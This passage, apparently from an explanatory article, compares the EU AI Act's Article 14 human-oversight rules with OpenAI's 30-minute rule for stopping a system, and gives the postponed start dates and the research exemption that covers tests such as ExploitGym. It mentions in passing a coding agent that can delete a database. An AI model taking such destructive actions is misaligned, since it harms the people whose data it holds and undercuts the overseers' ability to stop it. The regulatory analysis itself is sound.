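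The Act therefore covers the authority to stop a system, which OpenAI's account of June 27 left unclear. But Article 14 sets no time limit for a response and no rule for what an overseer should do when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers both, although it is a company policy that OpenAI can change. The nearest equivalent in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

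Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the Act will generally exempt research and testing before a system goes on the market, which would include tests like ExploitGym. The high-risk classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a coding agent doesn't qualify merely because it can delete a database.
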